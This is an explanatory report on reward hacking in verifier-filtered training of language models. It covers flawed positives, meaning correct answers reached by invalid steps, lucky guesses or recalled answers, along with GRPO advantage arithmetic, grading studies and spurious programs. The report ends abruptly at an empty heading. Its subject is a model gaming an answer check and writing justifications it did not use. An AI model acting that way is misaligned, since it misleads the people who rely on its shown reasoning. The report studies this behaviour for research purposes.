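# Reward hacking through unsound reasoning in verifier-filtered training of language models

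## How language models are trained on answers that pass a check

Language models learn much of their skill at mathematics and programming from their own attempts. A developer has the model write many solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed. Because the program usually doesn't check the intermediate steps, training can reinforce a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps just as it would a sound one. This report covers how such solutions affect a model and what developers can do about them.

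A short example problem is to find the area, in square centimetres, of a square with sides of 4 cm. One solution multiplies side by side, 4 × 4 = 16. Another adds the four sides as if that gave the area, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16. The second solution has calculated the perimeter, which is numerically equal to the area only when the side length is 4. For a square with sides of 5 cm, the same method gives 20, but the area is 25. A program that extracts the final number and compares it with a stored answer of 16 gives both solutions full marks.

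### Reasoning traces and verifiers

A model's reasoning trace is the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer (called "chain of thought" or "rationale" in many papers). Reasoning is sound when the steps are valid and together justify the answer. A flawed positive is a solution with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning, like the one that adds up the sides. Flawed positives include lucky guesses and solutions in which two errors cancel.

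A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects a model's output. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sorts common verifiers into three types: matching against a known answer, running code against tests, and checking formatting rules, such as a required layout. The matching can be very simple. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, checks answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, by comparing the last number in the model's output with the reference answer.

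An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning trace. Developers may deliberately leave the trace unscored. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reasoning model with one reward for correct final answers and another for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Neither reward depended on what the model wrote between the tags, because the developers hypothesized that human ideas of good reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

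Verifier-filtered training keeps or rewards outputs that a verifier accepts. The two main kinds are fine-tuning on the accepted solutions and reinforcement learning.

### Filtering, then fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen text, so that it assigns that text a higher probability, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The filtering approach uses the model's own successes as the text. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described an early and influential form. They started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples with written rationales. The basic loop has four steps:

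1. Show the model the worked examples followed by a new problem, so that it writes a rationale and then an answer. Do this for every problem in the training set.
2. Compare each answer with the known one and discard every solution that got it wrong.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the solutions that remain.
4. Attempt the problems again with the newly tuned model, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

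The full method also gives the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it failed. A model trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A fine-tuned model thirty times larger scored about the same.

Zelikman and colleagues state that the filter assumes rationales that lead to correct answers are of better quality than those that lead to wrong ones. This is plausible on average, but it only compares accepted solutions with rejected ones, so it can't be used to tell accepted solutions apart. They list as one of the method's contributions that nobody has to check whether the new rationales are correct.

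Rejection fine-tuning samples more solutions per problem. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions for each GSM8K training problem. They removed solutions with a wrong final answer or with arithmetic that failed a check in Python, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Fine-tuning on the result raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. The variety of solutions mattered more than their number. LLaMA-33B produced about 89 correct solutions per problem but fewer than three distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve.

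This filter is stricter than plain answer matching, but the perimeter solution would still pass it. The solution's arithmetic is right, and its list of equations differs from 4 × 4 = 16, so the procedure would keep it as an additional way to solve the problem.

The method remains in wide use. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, describe it as a binary filter that selects solutions for training by correctness alone. In their version, a teacher model writes the solutions and a different model trains on them, so the second model can learn from unsound reasoning that happened to reach a correct answer. They criticize the filter for discarding informative failures, but they call the accepted solutions a clean training signal.

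### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. For language models, the reward had usually come from a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human comparisons which outputs people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a verification function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

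The raw reward does not say how hard to push. Passing a problem that the model nearly always solves is little news; passing one that it nearly always fails is a good deal more. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better an output scored than the average alternative. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates that average with an extra network about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, avoids the extra network by sampling a group of solutions to the same problem and comparing them with one another. For solution *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*:

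$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model attempts the square problem eight times. Two solutions multiply the sides, one adds them up, and five give answers other than 16. The verifier accepts the three that reach 16, so each of those gets a reward of 1 and the other five get 0.

- The mean is 3/8 = 0.375.
- The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.
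- Each accepted solution has advantage (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29.
- Each rejected solution has advantage (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

(The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes; dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

The perimeter solution gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two sound solutions. Under an outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the advantage to every token of the solution, so training reinforces the false sentence about adding up the sides as much as the correct final number.

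For pass-or-fail rewards, Mroueh reduces the formula to a function of the pass rate *p*: an accepted solution gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a rejected one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If only one solution in eight passes, it gets about +2.65, even if it is a flawed positive. That is twice the push of the earlier example and the largest that a group of eight can give. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the problem contributes no push. Such groups are common. When Deng and colleagues sampled one 7-billion-parameter model on a large set of maths problems, it solved about 40% of the problems almost every time and about 18% almost never.

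The training algorithm then updates the model, the model samples new solutions, and the cycle repeats. To keep each change small, the algorithm limits, or "clips", how far a single update can move a probability, and it usually penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy (the KL penalty). The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question.

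### What the two families share, and where they part

Both methods multiply each solution's contribution to the update by a number. In rejection fine-tuning, the number is one for solutions in the training set and zero for discarded ones. In GRPO, the number is the advantage.

| Weight on a solution | Accepted, sound | Accepted, flawed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
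| GRPO, three of eight accepted | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to make every solution it keeps more likely. In any group with both accepted and rejected solutions, GRPO makes the accepted ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. *MulFeRL* (2026) proves that, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the GRPO update on such a group is in a direction that raises the average log-probability of the accepted solutions relative to the rejected ones. Neither row of the table separates solutions with sound reasoning from those with flawed reasoning.

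The importance of the downward push is less settled. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the two families on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. A refined form of rejection fine-tuning averaged 56.1% over three maths benchmarks and GRPO averaged 56.3%, so training on accepted solutions alone recovered nearly all of GRPO's gain. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) instead trained only on rejected solutions. With this method, Qwen3-4B reached 94.0% on the MATH benchmark, against 93.9% with GRPO. Training only on accepted solutions did not improve that model. The results are compatible if either signal can draw out ability the model already has, though the choice of model evidently matters. In both papers, training on accepted solutions alone narrowed the range of solutions a model produced.

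Training lowers the probability of every step in a rejected solution, correct or not, just as it raises the probability of every step in an accepted one. If a solution correctly sets up 4 × 4 and then writes 18, the correct setup also becomes less likely. *ResRL* (2026) identifies this as a side effect of penalizing rejected solutions, because they often share valid steps with accepted ones.

Mroueh derives the policy (the model's distribution over outputs) that GRPO would reach at each round if the model could adopt any distribution, with the KL penalty but without clipping. For a given question, this ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities for all accepted solutions by one common factor and those for all rejected solutions by a smaller one. The reward alone therefore leaves the ratio of flawed to sound solutions among those accepted unchanged. Suppose the reference model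 solves a problem soundly 30% of the time, reaches the answer by bad steps 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training lifts the pass rate from 40% to 90%, sound solutions rise to 67.5% and flawed positives to 22.5%. The flawed share, which is the fraction of accepted solutions that are flawed positives, is still a quarter, though flawed positives have more than doubled. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one problem also affects its solutions to others, which can move the ratio in either direction.

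### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A designer has a true reward, which captures what they want, and a proxy reward, which is what they can measure. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Typically, both rewards rise at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

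Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy, and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0; by the owner's values the scores are 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable when some change of policy raises one and lowers the other:

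$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average rewards that a policy earns under the proxy and the true reward.

For a model trained on checked answers, we can define the proxy reward as the fraction of problems it answers correctly, and the true reward as the fraction it answers correctly with sound reasoning. A model that solves 60% of problems, all with sound reasoning, scores 0.6 on both. If training raises its accuracy to 80% but half of those correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, the proxy reward rises to 0.8 and the true reward falls to 0.4. The pair is therefore hackable, because the proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls. This example shows only that such an outcome is possible, and experiments are needed to determine whether training leads to it.

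The example with the constant ratio does not meet the definition of reward hacking. Flawed positives more than doubled, but sound solutions also rose from 30% to 67.5%, so both the proxy reward and the true reward increased. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a policy that optimizes the proxy as reward hacking when its true reward is lower than the base policy's. By that standard, an increase in flawed positives counts as reward hacking only if sound solutions become rarer than they were before training.

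### Why outcome rewards became standard

The simplest reason to use an answer check is that it takes less work than a reward model. It needs only a set of problems with known answers and a few lines of code, whereas a reward model needs human comparisons, its own training run, and retraining when the main model improves beyond what it can reliably judge. Training with answer checks also produced strong results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

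The other reason is reward hacking. A reward model is a neural network that scores some bad answers too highly, and heavy optimization tends to push the policy toward those answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this happened in large-scale training. It still used reward models for general tasks, which have no answer key, but applied preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to hacking. *Tulu 3* found that adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's verdict gave worse results than the verdict alone.

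Verifiers are more resistant to over-optimization but not immune to it. *Tulu 3* reports that when the developers loosened the KL penalty while training with verifiable rewards, the model drifted further from its starting point and its average benchmark score usually fell. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* rejected both outcome and process neural reward models because they are open to hacking and require extra resources. Its training therefore judged whether a maths solution was correct by the final answer in the box.

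## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

A flawed positive has a correct final answer and at least one invalid step. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, write the definition as a formula. Take a solution with steps $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that gives the answer $\hat{a}$ to a problem whose reference answer is $a^*$. It is a flawed positive when

$$\hat{a} = a^* \quad \text{and} \quad \exists\, t \in \{1, \dots, n\} \text{ such that step } x_t \text{ is logically invalid.}$$

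A step is valid if it follows from the problem statement and the earlier steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to solutions of olympiad problems. Validity is separate from whether the model relied on the written steps to reach its answer, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls faithfulness.

### What counts as flawed

Many papers call flawed positives "false positives", but work on code often uses that term for accepted errors, which are wrong outputs that the verifier passes. An example is a sorting program that passes a weak set of tests but fails on other lists. The perimeter solution to the square problem is not an accepted error, because its answer, 16, is correct.

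An incomplete argument can still be sound if any reader can supply the missing steps, as when a solution goes straight from "x is positive and x² = 49" to "x = 7". But if a solution skips the hard part of an olympiad problem, the remaining steps do not justify the answer. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system in which a model checks and revises proofs. Its checker separates critical errors, where a step is false or illogical, from justification gaps, and the paper acknowledges that a minor gap may just be concise writing.

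A harmless slip is an error that the answer does not depend on. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must find where a point started from its position after six rounds of reflections and shifts. The model shows that two rounds return any point to its original position, so the point started where it ended. It then runs an unnecessary check and writes (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Without the check, the argument is complete and correct. The solution is still a flawed positive if the formula above is applied literally, and Mang and colleagues present it as one. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues let their human graders disregard minor errors that do not affect the answer.

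Reasoning models also make mistakes and then correct them, as in "1 + 1 = 3, wait, 1 + 1 = 2". Mang and colleagues do not count these as errors. *OPV* (2025) has a similar rule for its grading model, which also accepts a solution that tries several approaches if the conclusions are correct and at least one approach is sound. Ding and colleagues, however, suggest that a correct answer that depends heavily on long self-correction could be a kind of flawed positive.

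### Three hard cases

Mang and colleagues illustrate their categories with short examples, and three of them are useful tests of the definition.

One solution simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes and gets 1/4. This is a clear flawed positive, because the answer is right but cancelling digits is not a valid operation. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. For a fraction with the digits *ab* over *bc*, it works only when 9*ac* + *bc* = 10*ab*, and only four such fractions below 1 satisfy this: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

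Another solution checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that it is even for every n. All three calculations are correct and so is the conclusion. The invalid step is the generalization. By the same reasoning, n² + n + 41 would always be prime, since it is prime for every n from 1 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41². A sound solution would point out that n² + n = n(n + 1) and that one of any two consecutive integers is even. (Checking cases is a valid method when the cases cover every possibility.)

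The triangle example is harder to judge. Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible area of a triangle with a perimeter of 12 cm, and the solution correctly assumes that the triangle is equilateral. This step is valid if the solution cites the theorem that an equilateral triangle has the largest area for a given perimeter, but unjustified if it assumes equal sides only to simplify the calculation. The same habit would give a wrong answer if the problem also required a right angle. The two solutions may differ by a single sentence, so careful graders can disagree about such cases.

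### Six kinds of flawed positive

To build their taxonomy, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, drafted a list of ways faulty reasoning had led to correct answers. Four human annotators then checked the solutions and revised the list.

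| Category | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that the rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes several confused steps, then the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
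| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The categories differ considerably in severity. A missing check that x is not zero is a minor lapse in rigour, whereas a miracle step leaves out the derivation altogether. Outcome irrelevance is a mixed category. The solution that found x = −5 derived its answer from a false value, while the one with the faulty check did not use the false value. If graders ignored both the outcome irrelevance and neglected preconditions categories, the total would fall from 131 to 82.

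One solution can contain several of these flaws. In an example from the paper, the problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tries two pairs, and both fail at n = 1. It then proposes the correct answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, but gives no derivation (a miracle step). It checks this pair only at n = 1 and concludes that it is a solution (inductive overgeneralization). While arguing that no other pair works, it miscalculates f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, but this error does not affect the answer (outcome irrelevance).

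### Where miracle steps come from

A model may write the right answer after a derivation that does not lead to it because it can already produce that answer without reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model output only a final answer and using beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs as it generates them, to list its top 64 candidates. They then checked whether the list contained the correct answer.

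The correct answer was present for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was present for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed positives. The model therefore often has some access to the correct answer before it writes any steps, and more often when miracle steps occur.

Mang and colleagues think that memorization is a significant part of the explanation, meaning that the model saw the question and its answer during pretraining and can recall the answer but not the derivation. They argue that the problems were not easy, since the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones in a single attempt even when it writes out its reasoning. Blind guessing doesn't explain the results either, because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

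Informed guessing is harder to exclude. One AIME problem is to count the starting numbers up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win in a certain game. The model's candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, and the correct answer, 809, is two fifths of 2024, rounded down. A model could produce these numbers from the 2024 in the question without having seen the problem before. Mang and colleagues reply that a model relying on such cues should do much worse on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions, but the model's rates there were comparable. That counts against guessing as the whole explanation, though olympiad answers are often simple expressions such as f(n) = n.

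The comparison between 83% and 63% also has limits. The annotators found only 21 miracle steps, so the 83% figure probably rests on few problems. The 63% figure is already high, so easy access to the answer is common among flawed positives generally. The paper describes the link between miracle steps and memorization as correlational. Running the same probe on problems written after the model's training data was collected would help separate recall from guessing.

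Both shortcuts earn full marks under an outcome reward. A habit of guessing simple fractions may occasionally succeed on new problems, whereas a memorized answer helps with only one question.

### How common flawed positives are

Researchers noticed the problem before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became common. In 2022, Google researchers inspected by hand some of the correct answers from Minerva, their early language model for mathematics. They estimated that about 8% of these answers had unsound reasoning on average, and 30% at the hardest level. In 2024, the researchers who developed ReasonEval, a method for scoring individual reasoning steps, found that higher answer accuracy does not guarantee better steps.

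More recent estimates are often higher. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge solutions with correct answers from three other models and found that 20% to 40% were flawed. They also cite earlier work, including the ProcessBench dataset of annotated solutions, in which the flawed share reached 50% in some cases. The table below gives the flawed share in three studies with human graders. Some of the percentages are calculated from counts in the papers.

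| Study and models | Problems | Correct answers graded | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues: two trained versions of Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 316 | 14% |
| | AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| | AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| | OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |
| Ding and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B after training with an outcome reward | AIME 2025 | 20 | 5% |
| | AIME 2024 | 20 | 20% |
| | GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 20 | 50% |
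| Guo and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | OpenMathReasoning | 52 | 42% |
| | Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 46% |
| | International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 13 | 100% |

(The text of *Right Is Not Enough* gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but the paper's own table gives that figure as the sound share, and only this reading agrees with its overall total.)

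Difficulty explains part of the variation. In the first study, the flawed share was nearly four times as high on OlympiadBench as on MATH500. Wang and colleagues graded solutions from 2024 Llama and Qwen models and also found that the flawed share rose with benchmark difficulty. Specialization mattered too. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics had a lower flawed share than a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

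The form of the answer also affects how often unsound reasoning reaches it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing at random is right a quarter of the time. This probably contributes to the high rate on GPQA-Diamond, though samples of 20 are too small for precise comparisons. On IMO problems, the answer may be a simple formula that a contestant can find by trying small cases, while proving it takes most of the work.

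The most extreme figures come from a manual analysis cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Mahdavi and colleagues graded solutions to 455 problems from IMO shortlists. When OpenAI's o1 gave a correct final answer, its full solution was correct 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek-R1. These figures measure how often the models could justify an answer to olympiad standards, and are weak evidence about routine calculations.

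Stronger models seem to do better, but the best direct comparison uses an unusual set of problems. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever through flawed reasoning. They then gave each question once to four leading models of 2025. Human graders found these numbers of flawed solutions among the correct answers:

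- GPT-5: 4 of 29 (14%)
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8 of 27 (30%)
- Claude Sonnet 4: 11 of 26 (42%)
- o4-mini: 12 of 25 (48%)

The researchers chose questions that invite this kind of failure, so the percentages do not estimate how often the models reason badly in ordinary use. They do show that strong models can fail in the same way. On a geometry question about four points on a line, all the models ignored the different possible orders of the points. On another question, GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering that a denominator might be zero. The o4-mini figure may be too high because its answers were so short that graders had trouble assessing them.

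There is less direct evidence for newer models. *IMProofBench* (2025) tests models on research-level mathematics, and its updated results include GPT-5.4, which produced a complete solution in 49% of cases. On the 45 questions that also ask for a final answer, its answers scored 75%. The two percentages cover different sets of questions, so the difference between them is not the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. Across those 45 questions, answer scores correlated at 0.51 with human ratings of the models' progress, so final answers were a useful but rough guide to the quality of the solutions.

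### How the judge changes the count

Human grading is slow, so most large studies use a language model as the judge. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. For this purpose, precision is the fraction of flagged solutions that humans also consider flawed, and recall is the fraction of truly flawed solutions that the judge flags. Together they determine how far the judge's estimate will be off:

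$$\frac{\text{flawed share according to the judge}}{\text{flawed share according to humans}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments with those of human annotators on 859 solutions with correct answers. They report a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 83.2%, which measure how well Gemini identifies sound solutions. For identifying flawed ones, their counts give a precision of 76% (295 of the 388 solutions Gemini flagged) and a recall of 97% (295 of the 304 the humans flagged). Gemini therefore missed only 9 flawed solutions but flagged 93 that the humans accepted. Overall, it flagged 45% of the solutions, and the humans flagged 35%. On MATH500, where flawed solutions were rarest, it flagged 30% and the humans 14%.

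The instructions may be partly responsible, because Gemini was told to look for "imprecise points" as well as errors. Ding and colleagues found that smaller judges also often flagged trivial matters, such as unsimplified fractions. On their test set, Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of flawed positives, but its precision was only 69.4%, so it would overstate the flawed share by about 40%. Qwen3-32B, which they used for their estimate of 20% to 40%, had a recall of 90.8% and a precision of 85.1%, so it would overstate the share on that test set by only about 7%.

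On other material, judges are too lenient. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests them on solutions to very difficult problems and finds that many accept nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about an olympiad problem but proved it for only one input. The judge accepted the step, which the human annotators rejected.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how leniently models grade unsound reasoning that reaches a correct answer. They took correct solutions to maths problems and broke the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a premise from the question, removed an essential step from the solution, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models then graded the results from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. Claude Fable 5 detected the most flaws, at 83.4%, and GPT-5 detected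 51.6%. People detected 74.5% on an easier subset. All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures partly to "answer confirmation bias", in which a model often solves the problem itself and, when its answer matches the solution's, misses faulty steps. In open models, they replaced the internal representation of a correct final answer with that of a wrong one, which changed many of the verdicts. The bias matters for measuring flawed positives because every solution under review has a correct answer. Some of the disagreement may still come from different standards for what counts as sound. All the models did poorly when a step was missing, and people were close to chance on those cases too. As with concise proofs, it isn't always clear when an omission makes an argument unsound.

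A stricter judge can reject more sound reasoning without catching more flawed reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested models on students' explanations of correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash detected 83.6% of the misconceptions and correctly passed 94.0% of the sound explanations. Two Llama models detected about as many misconceptions but passed only 55% to 68% of the sound explanations. A model's estimate of how many correct answers rest on flawed reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without both of the model's error rates, preferably measured on problems of the same difficulty.

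### Verified Pass@N

Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N sampled solutions has the correct answer. Researchers use it to estimate what a model can do given many attempts. Verified Pass@N, also called CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if the reasoning in the same solution is sound.

For a single problem, let *s* be the probability that one attempt is sound and correct, and *f* the probability that it is a flawed positive. If the attempts are independent, then

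$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - (1 - s - f)^N, \qquad \text{Verified Pass@}N = 1 - (1 - s)^N.$$

If the model can solve a problem properly, more attempts eventually close the gap between Pass@N and Verified Pass@N. With *s* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, the gap is 10 percentage points for one attempt and about 4 points for eight. The gap grows with more attempts on a problem that the model can only answer by luck or recall. With *s* = 0 and *f* = 0.02, Pass@N rises from 2% for one attempt to 73% for 64, while Verified Pass@N stays at zero. A benchmark score averages over both types of problem. If the benchmark is hard for the model, many problems are of the second type, and extra sampling widens the average gap.

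Mang and colleagues found correct answers with unsound reasoning when they tested their outcome-trained model on AIME 2024. Ordinary Pass@N kept rising with more attempts, but Verified Pass@N began to level off at around 64. At 1,024 attempts, the verified score was 26.7% and the ordinary score was 31.2 points higher. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the model had found the right answer to about nine of them without ever producing a solution that the judge considered sound.

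Wang and colleagues found that correct answers reached by unsound reasoning inflate Pass@N more than Best-of-N, a method in which a reward model picks one of the N solutions. Pass@N gives credit if any solution has the right answer, however unlikely or badly argued it is. When the researchers counted only sound solutions, much of Pass@N's apparent advantage disappeared. They conclude that Pass@N overstates the potential gain from extra sampling or from training a model on its own best solutions.

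Verified Pass@N has its own weakness, because one mistaken approval by the judge counts a problem as solved. Gemini, the judge, approved about 3% of the flawed positives in the human comparison. If a model produced 100 flawed positives for a problem and the judge's errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken approval would be about 95%. The judge would probably repeat its verdict on similar solutions, so the real risk is lower, but verified scores at very large N may still be too high.

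### Whether a flawed positive is reward hacking

The answer depends on what the designer wants. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses the problem as one of a missing reward:

$$R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{train}} + R_{\text{missing}}$$

In verifier-filtered training, $R_{\text{train}}$ is the outcome reward. If the designer also wants valid steps, $R_{\text{missing}}$ rewards the quality of the reasoning. Xu proves that a model can be optimal for $R_{\text{train}}$ and still fall short on the true reward. This happens when the model reaches a point where some next step is as good as any other under $R_{\text{train}}$ but better than the model's average choice under $R_{\text{missing}}$.

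In the square problem, a model might always answer 16, multiplying the sides 75% of the time and adding them 25% of the time. Its training reward would always be 1, the maximum. If the true reward includes another point for sound reasoning, the model would average 1.75 and could reach 2 by always multiplying. The outcome reward doesn't favor that change because both methods earn the same reward.

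If the designer wants only the number, as when someone needs one area and will never see the working, the missing reward is zero and the perimeter solution is a good way to earn the true reward. The steps matter when someone uses them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives the examples of education, debugging and agents that use tools, where one wrong intermediate step can cause harm even if the final answer is right. A designer who cares only about answers may still object to flawed positives if the faulty method gives wrong answers to other problems, such as finding the area of a square with sides of 5 cm. In that case the missing reward is accuracy on those problems.

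Xu suggests that a model trained on outcomes may learn to retrieve or guess an answer first and then invent a justification. The proof shows that the training reward permits this behaviour, but not that training will produce it. In the illustration, the reward is equally compatible with a model that always multiplies.

Reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it requires more than falling short of the best possible true reward. Sound solutions must also become rarer than they were before training. Guo and colleagues and Mang and colleagues both describe correct answers with unsound reasoning as reward hacking. Their counts show that trained models produce many of these flawed positives, but do not establish that training made sound solutions rarer, as the stricter definition requires.

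## How accepted solutions teach faulty steps

A flawed positive in the training data can affect a model's answers to other problems, because the model learns the steps along with the answer. Researchers in semantic parsing dealt with a version of this problem several years before STaR.

### Spurious programs

A semantic parser translates a question into a program, which runs on a table or database and returns the answer. Writing the correct program for every training question requires expertise, so developers often train the parser on questions and answers alone and accept any program that returns the right answer. Some of these programs are spurious, in that they return the right answer without expressing the question's meaning.

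*Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) gives the example of a table of a runner's results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The runner came first in Finland in 2003 and in Thailand in 2007, so the answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the first-place rows and returns the venue of the last one. A spurious program returns the venue of the first-place row with the longest time. That is also Thailand, because the 2007 race was a relay and took much longer than the 400 metres in Finland.

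Pasupat and Liang's search found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that returned the right answer. In a hand-annotated sample, only about 3,000 per question were equivalent to the correct program. To remove the spurious programs, they made 30 altered versions of each table by resampling the cells in each column. They kept the five that best separated the candidate programs and asked crowd workers to answer the question again for each. On one altered table, the correct program returns China and the longest-time program returns Germany. Errors and ambiguities in the new answers eliminated every candidate in 11.3% of the examples and the correct programs in 9%. In the remaining examples, the method eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs.

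Unless removed, spurious programs can crowd out correct ones during training. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, attribute this partly to the search. A parser searches mostly among programs to which it already assigns high probability, so it can keep finding and reinforcing a spurious program without ever trying the correct one. Short programs tend to start out more probable because they involve fewer choices. Even when the search finds both programs, ordinary reinforcement learning weights each one's update by its current probability. A spurious program that is 100 times as probable as the correct one gets about 99% of the total weight, although both earn the same reward. GRPO has a similar bias because it gives every accepted solution in a group the same advantage but samples common solutions more often.

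Guu and colleagues added random choices to the search and weighted the accepted programs more evenly. On the domain with the most complex programs, their full method reached 46.2% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for a standard method. In another domain, however, giving every accepted program the same weight lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5%.

Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, tried to learn the missing part of the reward. They gave accepted programs an extra score based on features such as the program's length and how its contents related to the question, then adjusted the score to improve the parser's accuracy on held-out questions. The full method improved on earlier results by 1.2% and 2.4% on two benchmarks. The approach can detect spurious programs only if they fail on the held-out questions.

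Training on many examples also gives some protection against spurious programs. Guu and colleagues point out that "yellow hat" has the same correct reading in every example where it appears. Spurious programs might pick out the man in the yellow hat by his red shirt in one example and by his position in another. Across many examples, the updates towards spurious programs may cancel while those towards the correct reading add up. This protection is weaker when one wrong method works in many examples. The standard parser in their experiments learned such a method, and in testing it identified people only by their position in the line.

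### Reasoning written towards a known answer

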